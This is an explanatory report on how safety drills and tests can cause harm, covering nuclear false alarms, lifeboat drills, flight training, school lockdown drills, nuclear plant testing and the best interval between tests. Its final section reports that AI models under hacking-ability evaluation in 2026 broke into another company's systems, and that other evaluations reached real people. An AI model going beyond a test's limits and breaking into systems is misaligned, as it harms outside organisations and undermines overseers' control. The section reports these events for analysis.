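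The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses the archives of the Soviet Union's allies to argue that their intelligence services followed Able Archer closely, knew it was an exercise and did not expect an attack.

The alert in East Germany does not show that Soviet commanders were sure an attack was coming, since a commander who thought one very unlikely might also have armed his aircraft to be safe. The 1981 speech does not show this either, because it records what the KGB was told to look for, not what anyone believed two years later. There is good evidence for a precautionary alert but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for a real attack, so Able Archer is not a proven example of such a mistake.

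A Soviet exercise caused a smaller alarm in the United States. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. US commanders called a threat assessment conference, the middle of three levels of emergency meeting. They called only four of these in 1979 and 1980. The simulated attack of November 1979 and the corrupted line checks of 3 June 1980 led to two of the others, so three of the four began with an exercise or a test.

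### Do safeguards create new false warnings?

Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that such events were more than bad luck, because serious accidents are normal in organisations as complicated as the US nuclear command. Extra safeguards do not always help, because each one adds parts that can fail and interact in ways nobody planned.

One of his examples comes from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to warn of missiles launched from there. On the morning of 28 October 1962, its operators were checking that the radar worked by running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD that a missile was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion followed.

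The line checks of 1980 fit the argument just as well. They were meant to reveal a dead line before an attack, but because they looked like real warnings, a single faulty chip could turn them into false alarms.

Scholars of "high-reliability organisations", such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are rarer than the danger would suggest, and gave much of the credit to constant training and overlapping checks. On this view, the false warnings at NORAD were successes. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, and none led to the highest-level meeting, which would have included the president. Brown drew the same conclusion from the events of November 1979, although as defence secretary he had a reason to reassure Carter.

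The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over whether the checks would have worked in worse circumstances. Sagan asked what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, since sensor data might then have seemed to confirm the false warning. He also asked about a crisis between the two countries, when officers might have been more willing to believe the warning.

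The checks worked in 1979 and 1980 because they were independent of NORAD's computers. The satellites and one of the main radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, so a fault in those computers could not corrupt everything that officers saw. At Moorestown in 1962, the overlapping radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating. In 1971 and 2020, there was no check on a single operator's alert before it reached the public. The high-reliability argument is persuasive only where a second source of information exists and someone has a few minutes to consult it.

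Independent checks also protect only the side that has them. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert. One official could not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Do false alarms weaken the next response?

Hart and Goldwater were impressed by how quickly officers rejected the false data in June 1980, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of stray data. A week after the November alert, Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, wrote in an internal State Department (1979) memo that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

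Strategic Air Command deliberately became slower to react. Before June 1980, its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. This was sensible, but in a real attack the check would have used up some of the few minutes available for the crews to escape.

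Members of the public have no sensor data to compare, so they may stop paying attention. Tornado warnings are the best place to look for this "cry wolf" effect because American forecasters issue many of them and about three in four are false. This share, which researchers call the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, after allowing for tornado strength and other influences on casualties. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio, roughly the difference between an average area and one with noticeably more false alarms than most, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

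Surveys of how people respond to false alarms have given mixed results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

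Both surveys found that people had little idea of their county's ratio, which makes the casualty figures harder to interpret. People might react to repeated false alarms without keeping count, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in ways the statistics did not fully capture, such as how many homes have a safe place to shelter. The surveys are also limited because people do not always do what they say they would. A moderate cry-wolf effect seems likely for tornadoes, though its size is uncertain.

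This is harder to apply to false alerts from exercises. A false tornado warning usually accompanies a real storm, so residents can see why the forecaster was worried. An alert about a nuclear plant where nothing has happened may instead make people doubt the sender's competence. But most people will receive such an alert at most once in their lives, while some Americans hear several false tornado warnings a year. Ontario issued two real alerts about COVID-19 in the five months after the Pickering mistake. Comparing how people there and elsewhere in Canada responded to alerts like these would provide more direct evidence than tornado data.

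## How often do drills hurt the people who take part?

Shipping has some of the best records of people hurt in drills, because international rules require crews to practise launching their lifeboats and official investigators publish reports on the accidents. But these records leave out the drills that went well, so they cannot be used to work out how often drills hurt people. The records for flight training and armed-attacker drills are less complete, though a few well-documented cases show what made those exercises dangerous.

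### Counting lifeboat accidents

*Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), lists 125 incidents from the branch's accident reports for 1989 to 1999. Twelve seafarers died, all in exercises or tests that experienced crew were carrying out or supervising. In the same decade MAIB received no report of a ship using its lifeboats to evacuate anyone.

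MAIB said the 12 deaths were 16 per cent of all deaths in reportable accidents on merchant ships, but the correct share is 14 per cent. MAIB appears to have divided the 12 by the 73 deaths in other accidents instead of by the full total of 85. Lifeboat accidents still killed as many people as either entering confined spaces or falling overboard, the two largest other causes. MAIB's total of 87 injuries is also doubtful, because it includes seven from davits, the crane arms that hold the boats, but MAIB wrote in the text that davit failures injured nobody.

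Five accidents caused the 12 deaths, and six of those deaths happened because a single hook opened too early. With so few fatal accidents, one more or one fewer would have changed the decade's total a great deal.

InterManager (2024), a trade association for ship managers, told the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO) that it knew of 538 incidents worldwide involving lifeboats and other rescue craft between 1980 and 1 May 2024. These included 50 near misses and happened on merchant ships, cruise ships, naval vessels and oil rigs. Only 19 per cent were in the IMO's database.

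Published death tolls for lifeboat incidents differ. *Lifeboat Incidents*, from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, gives InterManager's figures for 1981 to 2023 as about 420 deaths and 346 serious injuries. In *Why lifeboat safety must be taken seriously*, InterManager's secretary general, Kuba Szymanski, wrote of some 540 deaths, but he may have confused deaths with incidents, of which there were 538. Seatrade Maritime's *What's going wrong with lifeboats?* gives only 117 deaths, perhaps from an earlier version of the database. The figure of 420 seems the most usable because it comes with a stated period and a separate count of injuries.

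According to IIMS, more than 98 per cent of the lifeboat incidents happened outside real emergencies. Crews launch lifeboats regularly for practice and very rarely to escape, so most accidents would happen in practice even if a real launch were many times more dangerous.

Lifeboat launches lead to roughly one recorded incident in every 11,000, though this estimate is crude. Szymanski puts the world's container ships, bulk carriers and tankers at about 34,000, and the rules require a crew to launch each lifeboat at least once every three months. If each ship launched just one boat a quarter, there would be about 136,000 launches a year, while InterManager's 538 incidents average about 12 a year. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because many accidents go unreported, some of the recorded ones happened during maintenance, most ships carry more than one boat, and some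 crews may skip launches.

### How hooks and wires fail

A typical lifeboat hangs from two wires, with a hook at each end of the boat. Ships built since July 1986 must have hooks that the crew can open while the hooks are still carrying the boat's weight, so that the boat can get away even if the wires are taut. This also means a faulty hook can drop the boat from a great height.

In the design that MAIB explained, a rotating part called a cam presses against the tail of the hook to keep it shut, and the boat's weight makes the tail push back. When the cam is fully closed, this force acts very close to the cam's pivot and has little turning effect. If the crew only partly reset the cam, the force acts further from the pivot and may turn it. As the cam turns, the distance grows, so the turning effect increases until the hook flies open. The boat then swings from its other end, and its weight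 often tears that attachment away too.

MAIB found that crews often caused these accidents by resetting the hook incorrectly after an earlier launch. A corroded control cable could also stop the hook from closing fully. Either way, the hook might hold for weeks and then open without warning before the boat next reached the water. A fault left by one drill could therefore kill people during the next.

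Hooks accounted for only 11 of MAIB's 125 incidents but seven of the 12 deaths, while winches accounted for 32 incidents and no deaths. The number of incidents was therefore a poor guide to which equipment needed attention first.

On 10 February 2013, the crew of the cruise ship Thomson Majesty lowered three lifeboats during a drill at Santa Cruz de La Palma in the Canary Islands. As they hoisted one back up with eight people on board, its forward wire broke. The boat swung down on its rear hook to an angle of about 45 degrees, and then that end failed too, according to a safety alert from Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (2022). Five crew members died and three were injured (Maritime Professional, 2014). The wire had broken where it was already corroded, and it looked unlubricated, according to Cruise Industry News' *Investigation of Lifeboat Drop Faults Corroded Rope Wire* (2014).

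The drill exposed the crew to a danger they would not have faced in a real evacuation, because a crew abandoning ship does not hoist a full lifeboat back up. But the corroded wire might also have broken in an evacuation, with many more people in the boat. An inspection that found the corrosion would have revealed the same problem without putting anyone in the boat.

### A mistake on Harmony of the Seas

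The worst equipment failures can follow a simple human error. On 13 September 2016, the crew of the cruise ship Harmony of the Seas held a drill at Marseille with its nine port-side lifeboats. Metal catches at the bow and stern held each boat in place until the crew retracted them. On boat 14, a deckhand retracted the stern catch, but the engineer working with him forgot the bow catch while busy with other jobs, including fitting the pins that stop the hooks from opening by accident.

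The deckhand told a supervisor that the stern was ready, and the supervisor thought he meant the whole boat. Neither could see the catch at the bow. Five men got in, and the deckhand released the brake. The stern dropped while the bow stayed in place, the boat tilted steeply, and both ends slipped off their hooks. One man died and four were injured.

The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the marine safety investigation into a lifeboat fall* (2017), which French investigators wrote, found that a switch would have stopped the electric winch from lowering the boat while a catch was still closed. But the switch had no effect because the crew were lowering the boat by gravity, as they would have to in an evacuation.

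The man who died had taken part in six earlier drills. The ship's database recorded who attended each one, so individual shipowners may already have the figures needed to calculate an injury rate for drills.

### Lowering the boat without its crew

The IMO's rules say that crews should conduct drills, as far as practicable, as if there were a real emergency. In 2009, the IMO added guidance that crews could leave out parts that involved unnecessary risk, such as lowering a boat with everyone on board.

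The IMO had already started to change the rules. Free-fall lifeboats slide off a ramp and drop into the sea, but from July 2008, according to IIMS, crews could lower them with other equipment and get in afterwards. In 2009, according to Szymanski, the IMO's safety committee agreed that the operating crew did not have to be on board any lifeboat during a launch unless the captain thought it necessary. Crews still have to practise steering the boat in the water.

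The owner of Harmony of the Seas kept the crewed launch but added a trial run. Under the new procedure, two people check each step, and the crew first lower the empty boat to a metre above the water, by winch and then by gravity. They raise it again before five people get in. The trial would have revealed the closed catch because the winch would not have moved. The drill no longer matches an evacuation, so the procedure requires instructors to teach the emergency version separately.

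Nobody seems to have measured how many lives these changes have saved. The Maritime Executive's *Three Dead, One Injured in Lifeboat Accident on Malaysian FSO* says keeping crews off the boats "regularly saves lives", but gives no figures. InterManager told the IMO that the number of injuries from rescue craft had stayed fairly constant from year to year. Better reporting could be hiding an improvement, so this doesn't show the reforms failed.

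People also still have to board lifeboats to maintain them. In one accident off Malaysia, a lifeboat fell from an oil storage vessel, killing three workers and injuring a fourth. Early reports called it a drill, but the operator, Petronas, said the workers were doing maintenance, as The Straits Times' *Three people killed, one injured in accident at Petronas floating vessel* also reported. In a Canadian case, an engineer testing a lifeboat's steering accidentally released the boat and fell with it into the water. He was seriously injured, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23P0235*.

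Better equipment would protect maintenance workers as well as crews in drills. New IMO requirements for some hook systems and for lowering speeds were due to take effect in January 2026. The IMO has also been working on equipment that would let crews test a free-fall boat's release without launching it, according to ABS's *MSC 110 Brief*.

It is unclear how many lifeboat accidents better equipment alone could prevent. Szymanski calls design failure their biggest root cause. But Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, analysed InterManager's data and attributed only 23.8 per cent of accidents to equipment, according to Marine Link's *23.8% of Lifeboat Accidents Caused by Equipment Issues* (2021). Szymanski and Lloyd's Register may be classifying the same accidents differently. If a sailor fails to reset a hook because its mechanism is hard to see and the manual is confusing, an investigator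 could reasonably blame either the sailor or the design.

### Practising emergencies in the air

Pilots have to know how to fly after an engine fails. When they practise this in a real aircraft, an instructor cuts the power on one side and the trainee tries to keep control with the remaining power. Near the ground there is little time to recover from a mistake.

On 30 March 1967 a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans airport while a trainee captain was practising a landing with two of its four engines at low power. The crash killed all six people on board and 13 on the ground.

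A drill can even be harder to handle than the emergency it simulates. In March 2010, two pilots died at Darwin, Australia, when their Embraer Brasilia crashed during a simulated engine failure just after take-off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the instructor had pulled the power back to flight idle, which left the propeller creating a lot of drag. In a real engine failure, an automatic system should have turned the blades edge-on to the air. The trainee therefore had to cope with the equivalent of an engine failure and a failure of that system at the same time.

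Simulators remove the danger of practising emergencies in real aircraft. In 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a plan that let airlines move more of their training into approved simulators, and eventually all the flying needed to qualify on a new type. Elsewhere, pilots continued to practise in real aircraft, particularly smaller ones. Three pilots died near Renmark, South Australia, in 2017 while practising an engine failure after take-off in a Cessna Conquest. Instructors simulate engine failures every day, but nobody counts how many they simulate in total.

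A simulator cannot show whether a particular aircraft's equipment works. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 that XL Airways Germany was returning to Air New Zealand took off from Perpignan, France, for a check flight. The pilots wanted to confirm that the aircraft would automatically prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found that water had entered two of the three sensors that measure this angle when workers rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier. The water froze during the flight and jammed both sensors in similar positions. Since their readings matched, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The pilots slowed down at about 3,000 feet, much lower than the test programme specified, and waited for the protection to activate, but it did not. The aircraft stalled and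 crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

The test programme listed the speeds at which the protection should have taken effect. The pilots could have used these speeds as an abort criterion, a condition set beforehand that ends a test at once. Instead, they relied on the protection they were testing and kept slowing down after it failed to respond, at a height that left them little room to recover.

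### Armed-attacker drills

Drills for a gun attack can frighten people as well as injure them. On 30 November 2015, Strathmore University in Nairobi held one that included the sound of gunfire, without warning most students and staff. Gunmen had killed 148 people at another Kenyan university, in Garissa, seven months earlier. People at Strathmore jumped from windows to escape, dozens were injured, and a member of staff died.

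In December 2022 the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, announced over its loudspeakers that there were intruders in the building. Staff and patients did not know it was a drill. They hid and barricaded themselves in, and armed police responded to calls for help. Michigan later agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit.

Both drills depended on deception, so they are a poor guide to ordinary school drills. About 95 per cent of US public schools practised lockdowns in the 2015–16 school year, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, but there is no matching count of injuries or lasting distress.

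The most widely quoted figures on distress come from a 2021 study by Georgia Tech researchers and Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. *Impacts of school shooter drills on the psychological well-being of American K-12 school communities*, by Mai ElSherief and colleagues, compared social media posts linked to 114 schools in 33 states from the 90 days before a drill and the 90 days after it. Signs of depression in the posts rose by 39 per cent and signs of stress and anxiety by 42 per cent.

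A change that lasts for weeks is more worrying than brief distress, but the study cannot show how many children became ill. It used software to look for patterns in the language of posts, as the research on Hawaii's false alert did, and no doctor examined anyone. The posts came from parents and teachers as well as students, and young children hardly appear in them. The overall figures also combine different kinds of drill, so they don't show whether a calm, announced lockdown drill is harmful.

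The US National Academies reviewed the wider evidence in *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) and advised schools to announce drills beforehand and to avoid deception and highly realistic simulations of an attack. Although the research is limited, this advice is sensible because schools that follow it can still practice locking doors and staying quiet.

### What do realism and surprise add?

A good argument for realistic drills is that easy ones can teach people a procedure that is dangerous in an emergency. Lifeboat drills provide some of the evidence. MAIB found that crews often left out the heavy ropes that hold a boat against the ship while people board, because they could manage with lighter lines when only a few people were in the boat. This became normal practice, although the lighter lines might break under a full load. Captains also hold drills in good weather, so crews rarely find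 out how they or their equipment would cope in a storm.

Experiments with pilots support using surprise in training. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded well to emergencies presented as in training, but were slower and less consistent when the same problems came unexpectedly. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had one group of pilots practise with varied, unpredictable failures and another with predictable ones. The first group did better when a new problem surprised them.

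These pilots knew they were in a simulator and not in danger, but they did not know which problem was coming. The experiments therefore support unpredictable practice, but provide no evidence for making people believe that a gunman is in the building.

Jaclyn Schildkraut and colleagues studied ordinary lockdown drills in a New York state school district for *Locks, Lights, Out of Sight* (2020). Students felt better prepared afterwards but less safe at school. Attacks on any one school are too rare for a study like this to show whether drills save lives.

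The reforms on ships, in aviation and in schools removed the danger or the deception but kept most of the practice. Sailors still launch and steer lifeboats, but they can board once the boat is afloat. Airline pilots still practice handling engine failures, and instructors can now include failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Students can learn to lock a classroom door without hearing gunfire.

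Crews do lose some practice with the safer drills. A crew that always boards its lifeboat in the water never learns what it is like to go down the side of a ship in one, and may be less ready to do it at night in a rough sea. This lost practice could lead to more deaths than the safer drills prevent. That depends on how often ships need their lifeboats and how much worse an unpractised crew performs, and the accident records don't measure either.

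## How often should a safety system be tested if the test carries its own risk?

Testing a standby system more often shortens the time a hidden fault can go unnoticed, but it also causes more accidents. The best figures on this trade-off come from nuclear power stations, because regulators require them to run thousands of tests a year and report the mishaps.

### What routine tests do to a nuclear plant

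Staff at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania carried out 14,888 safety tests in 1986, more than 40 a day. Stello (1988) reported this figure to the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Staff Actions to Reduce Testing at Power*. The NRC's operating rules accounted for about 98 per cent of the tests.

Across the country, tests were causing less than one unplanned reactor shutdown per plant per year. Such a shutdown, called a trip, adds risk because other safety systems then have to work. If Limerick's workload was typical, the average test had less than about a 1-in-15,000 chance of causing a trip.

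Some tests were far riskier than that average. Kim and colleagues studied 30 boiling water reactors and estimated that a test of the main steam isolation valves had a 6.7 per cent chance of causing a trip. They estimated a 0.17 per cent chance for the weekly test of the system that stops the turbine from spinning too fast.

Both estimates are shaky because they rest on only three trips from the valve test and six from the turbine test. Dividing the three trips by the 120 valve tests the researchers assumed gives 2.5 per cent. They got 6.7 per cent because they took the overall frequency of this kind of upset from a risk model of one plant, and that figure was more than twice the rate in their own data.

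Small defects can cause a trip, or automatic shutdown, during a test. During a turbine test at the Dresden 3 reactor in Illinois in January 1985, a valve contaminated with grease stuck open and produced a false overspeed signal, which shut down the turbine and then the reactor. Turbine valve tests also require operators to lower the plant's power temporarily, and the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* notes that this reduction itself makes a trip more likely.

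A test can also reduce a plant's margin for error. On 3 August 1979, technicians at Turkey Point in Florida were testing the protection system of Unit 4 when a voltage spike hit a second protection channel and the reactor tripped. Such systems generally shut the reactor down when two channels signal a fault, so with one channel under test, a single false signal was probably enough. The NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979) reports that the trip led to a loss of outside power and that Unit 3 also tripped.

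Wear from testing is harder to count than trips. Stello reported that testing did the most damage to emergency diesel generators and some feedwater pumps. He also reported that tests and inspections accounted for about 20 per cent of reactor workers' annual radiation dose.

By 1988 NRC staff were approving plans to cut tests of protection instruments, the main source of test-related trips, to about a third of their previous number. In the NRC's *Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out-of-Service Times*, staff expected one such change to make the protection system slightly less available but reduce false trips.

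The NRC then reviewed all the tests that its rules required while a reactor was running, and published the results as NUREG-1366. The NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993) reports that most of these tests were important and only a small fraction needed to be done less often. The harm from testing therefore justified cutting back particular tests, but not giving up routine testing.

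### The Browns Ferry fire

Counts of trips leave out rare accidents with much larger consequences. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall into the reactor building. The plant kept the air pressure in that building slightly lower than outside so that any leak would draw air in instead of letting radioactive material out. To find leaks, the workers held a candle near the seals and watched whether the flame bent towards the wall.

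The draught pulled the flame into the plastic foam sealant, which caught fire. The fire spread along the cables and burned for about seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, including many that served safety systems, and Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling. Operators kept the fuel covered with water using pumps meant for other purposes. The fire did not damage the reactor core or harm the public, but the two reactors that had been running stayed shut for more than a year.

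The test caused the fire, which would not have started that day without the candle. The foam and the closely packed cables made it much worse, and another flame might have lit them later. But testing for leaks less often would have been a poor remedy, because the workers could have found the same leaks with almost no risk of fire by checking for draughts with something that does not burn.

### The valves at Three Mile Island

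The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that normally supplied water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Three emergency pumps started as designed, but no water got through because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and probably forgot to reopen them, though investigators could not confirm this.

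An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. Lights in the control room had shown that they were shut, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody had noticed the other.

These valves are a well-known example of a test that left protection switched off, but they were not the main cause of the accident. The presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that eight minutes without emergency feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, although the discovery added to the operators' confusion. According to the EPRI Journal (1980), the serious damage came from a relief valve that stuck open and let reactor coolant escape. Operators did not realise for more than two hours that it was open. They also cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the system was too full, and about half the core melted.

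The slip could have mattered much more in another accident, because the same test had put both emergency lines out of action at once.

### Working out the best interval

A simple formula shows how the danger of a test should affect its frequency. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of f a year, and demands, which are real events that require the system, arise at a rate of d a year. A demand that occurs while the system is broken causes a loss of C. Each test has a probability p of causing an accident, which causes a loss of K. The owner tests every T years and repairs any fault as soon as a test finds it.

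If faults appear at a rate of f a year and the system is tested every T years, the chance that a fault appears between two tests is about fT, provided fT is small. The fault is equally likely to appear early or late in the interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The system is therefore dead for about fT/2 of the time. If the system is needed d times a year, and each demand it fails to meet causes a loss of C, the expected loss from hidden faults is dfTC/2 a year.

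The owner carries out 1/T tests a year, and each has an expected cost of pK. The expected loss from test accidents is therefore pK/T a year. Adding the two gives:

Yearly loss = dfTC/2 + pK/T

A longer interval increases the loss from hidden faults and reduces the loss from test accidents. The total is lowest when a small change in T shifts the two by the same amount in opposite directions. In calculus terms, this is where the derivative, dfC/2 − pK/T², equals zero, so:

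Best interval: T = √(2pK/(dfC))

At this interval the two losses are equal. The interval grows with the square root of the test's risk, so a test that becomes four times as dangerous should take place half as often.

In an invented example, a standby system develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average (f = 0.1) and is needed once in a hundred years (d = 0.01). A failure on demand costs 1,000 units of money. One test in a thousand causes an accident (p = 0.001), which costs 100 units. The best test interval is √(0.2/1) ≈ 0.45 years, or a little over five months.

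| Test interval | Yearly loss from hidden faults | Yearly loss from test accidents | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.001 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| One month | 0.04 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 0.45 years | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| One year | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Never | about 10 in the long run | 0 | about 10 |

Without tests, the system eventually fails and stays failed, so almost every demand causes the full loss of 1,000. Testing at the best interval prevents more than 95 per cent of these losses. But daily tests would cause more than three times as much loss as never testing, even though each test is very unlikely to cause an accident.

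The owner does not need to find the exact best interval. Testing twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total loss by only 25 per cent, although an error of a factor of ten makes the loss about five times as large.

If an accident during a test costs 10,000 instead of 100, the formula gives an interval of about 4.5 years and a yearly loss of about 4.5. At that interval fT is 0.45, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend using it only when fT is below 0.1. Without the approximation, the best interval is about 5.3 years and the yearly loss is about 4.1. Testing is still much better than never testing, even though an accident during a test now costs ten times as much as the failure the tests are meant to prevent.

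### The calculation for a real valve

Kim and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for the main steam isolation valves, using the risk of damage to the reactor core as the measure of harm. With a test every three months, hidden faults in the valves contributed about 5.2 in ten million to the yearly chance of core damage, and trips during the tests contributed about 1.8 in ten million.

Since hidden faults were the larger danger on this schedule, the plants could have tested more often. The two risks became equal at an interval of 54 days. The researchers called this the minimum interval, because testing more often would add more risk from trips than it removed. Total risk is also lowest at this interval, for the same reason as in the formula above.

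The researchers nevertheless suggested that plants could test less often. Extending the interval from 91 to 150 days would raise the total from about 7.0 to 9.6 chances in ten million, which they described as marginal. The increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it is a 38 per cent rise. Their argument makes sense if less testing saves staff time and reduces radiation exposure, neither of which the calculation included.

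Testing every two weeks, as one of the plants did, would raise the total to about 12.6, nearly all of it from the tests. But if the chance of a trip per test was 2.5 per cent, as the direct count suggests, the best interval would fall from 54 days to about 33. The evidence against testing every two weeks is therefore fairly strong, while choosing between one month and three requires data the study did not have.

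### Time out of service and undetected faults

Many systems cannot respond to an emergency during a test. If each test takes the system out of service for s years, it adds an expected cost of dCs, which the owner can include by replacing pK in the formula with pK + dCs. In the invented example, a test that takes a full day raises the expected cost per test from 0.1 to about 0.13, and the best interval rises from 0.45 to 0.5 years.

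If staff forget to switch the system back on after one test in a hundred and discover this only at the next test, the system is off for about 1 per cent of the time. This is true whatever the interval between tests, because less frequent tests lead to fewer slips but each lasts longer. In the example, this adds about 0.1 a year to the loss. Having someone check the system soon after each test would reduce it.

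A walk around the plant to verify valve positions might have found the closed valves at Three Mile Island before anyone needed them. But Stello listed such walks among the tests that exposed workers to the most radiation.

Routine tests also miss some faults. Suppose the system in the example has another kind of fault, which arises once in a hundred years and is revealed only by a complete overhaul every ten years. This fault adds an average of about 0.5 a year to the loss, which is more than the whole loss at the best test interval. More frequent routine tests would not reduce this added loss.

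The NRC gave this as one reason to keep testing reactor trip systems monthly instead of more often. Its reviewers noted that tests cannot detect every potential failure, and judged that testing more than once a month would hardly reduce the estimated chance of failure.

The benefit of testing diesel generators more often can run out quickly. Kim and colleagues used a 2 per cent chance that a generator fails when needed, however recent its last test, plus 2 chances in 100,000 per hour that it develops a fault while idle. On those figures, a generator would fail about 4.2 per cent of the time it is needed with quarterly tests and about 2.7 per cent with monthly tests. Even constant testing could not reduce this below 2 per cent, so going lower would require a better generator or a second one.

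### When tests wear the equipment out

f is fixed in the formula, but repeated starts can make an engine more likely to fail. Kim and colleagues modelled diesel generators with a chance of failure that grows with every test since the last overhaul. They then calculated when a test would start to add more risk through wear than it removed by finding faults.

Monthly tests stopped being worthwhile after 61 tests, or about five years, and quarterly tests after 111 tests, or about 28 years. The total risk after those 28 years was about three times the total after five years of monthly tests, so the longer period does not by itself favour quarterly testing. Quarterly tests remained worthwhile for longer partly because there were more undiscovered faults for each one to find. The figures are a better guide to when a generator needs an overhaul than to how often staff should test it.

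Staff should test a deteriorating generator less often if starting the engine causes most of the damage, and more often if most of it comes from corrosion during idle periods. NRC rules required extra tests for generators that had failed several times recently. If a generator was wearing out from too many starts, those tests could have led to more failures and then to still more tests.

### Where the formula breaks down

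The owner of a system usually does not know p, the chance that a test causes an accident. Even a hundred tests without an accident are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of up to about 3 per cent per test. In the invented example, a 3 per cent chance would lengthen the best interval between tests from 0.45 years to about 2.4 years.

Near misses can help in estimating how risky a test is. Workers at Browns Ferry put out a similar small fire two days before the large one. That was good evidence that the candle test was dangerous, but they kept using candles.

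Testing less often can also make each test more likely to cause an accident. Kim and colleagues warned that staff who perform a test only once a year become less familiar with it and more likely to make mistakes. They advised against using their calculations to justify much more than doubling an interval. An owner who wants a longer interval can extend it in steps and check whether mistakes become more common.

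If an accident during a test could be catastrophic, the formula can give a test interval even when the owner should not test at all. Suppose that K in the example is 100,000, so that each test carries an expected loss of 100. The formula gives an interval of about 14 years, but a calculation without the approximation puts the yearly loss on that schedule at about 11.7, compared with about 10 for never testing. A working system prevents a loss of 10 a year and lasts ten years on average before its next hidden fault. A test that finds and repairs a fault therefore prevents a loss of about 100, which only offsets the expected loss from the test itself, and about a quarter of the tests on this schedule would find no fault.

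Expected costs are also a poor guide when a single accident could destroy the organisation or harm people who never agreed to the risk. It is then better to change the test than to adjust its frequency. Operators can test while the plant is shut down, test one part at a time, or set conditions for stopping the test while recovery is still easy. These changes reduce p or K, though the test may then reveal less about how the whole system would work in an emergency.

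A fixed interval also makes little sense for a system that changes between tests. The formula assumes that faults are equally likely to appear on any day, but a software update or a rewired panel can introduce one at a known moment. A test from the week before the change is weak evidence that the system still works after it. Owners of such systems need to test after each significant change. The same would apply to a shutdown system for AI services that companies update every few weeks.

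Finally, the formula assumes that the owner repairs every fault as soon as a test reveals it. If repairs in the example take a year, the system spends another 10 per cent of the time out of action and the yearly loss rises from 0.45 to about 1.45. If the owner never repairs anything, the tests add risk and give no protection. Stello argued that better maintenance could do more for reactor safety than testing, because many of the failures that tests revealed came from dirt and loose or broken parts that staff should have dealt with earlier.

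Real emergencies can also reveal faults that nobody corrects. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as Three Mile Island's operators later did, but they recognised the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island when its relief valve stuck open 18 months later.

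## How did safety tests of AI models reach real organisations in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had seen warning signs for weeks but had not done enough to prevent the break-in. Two other testers soon reported that their own tests had reached real people and organisations. They were Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that looks for dangerous abilities in AI.

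All of these tests were AI evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do, and these ones measured a dangerous ability. They are evidence of how a test can go beyond its limits. None of them was a drill for shutting AI down, so they are not evidence of what happens when someone switches an AI service off.

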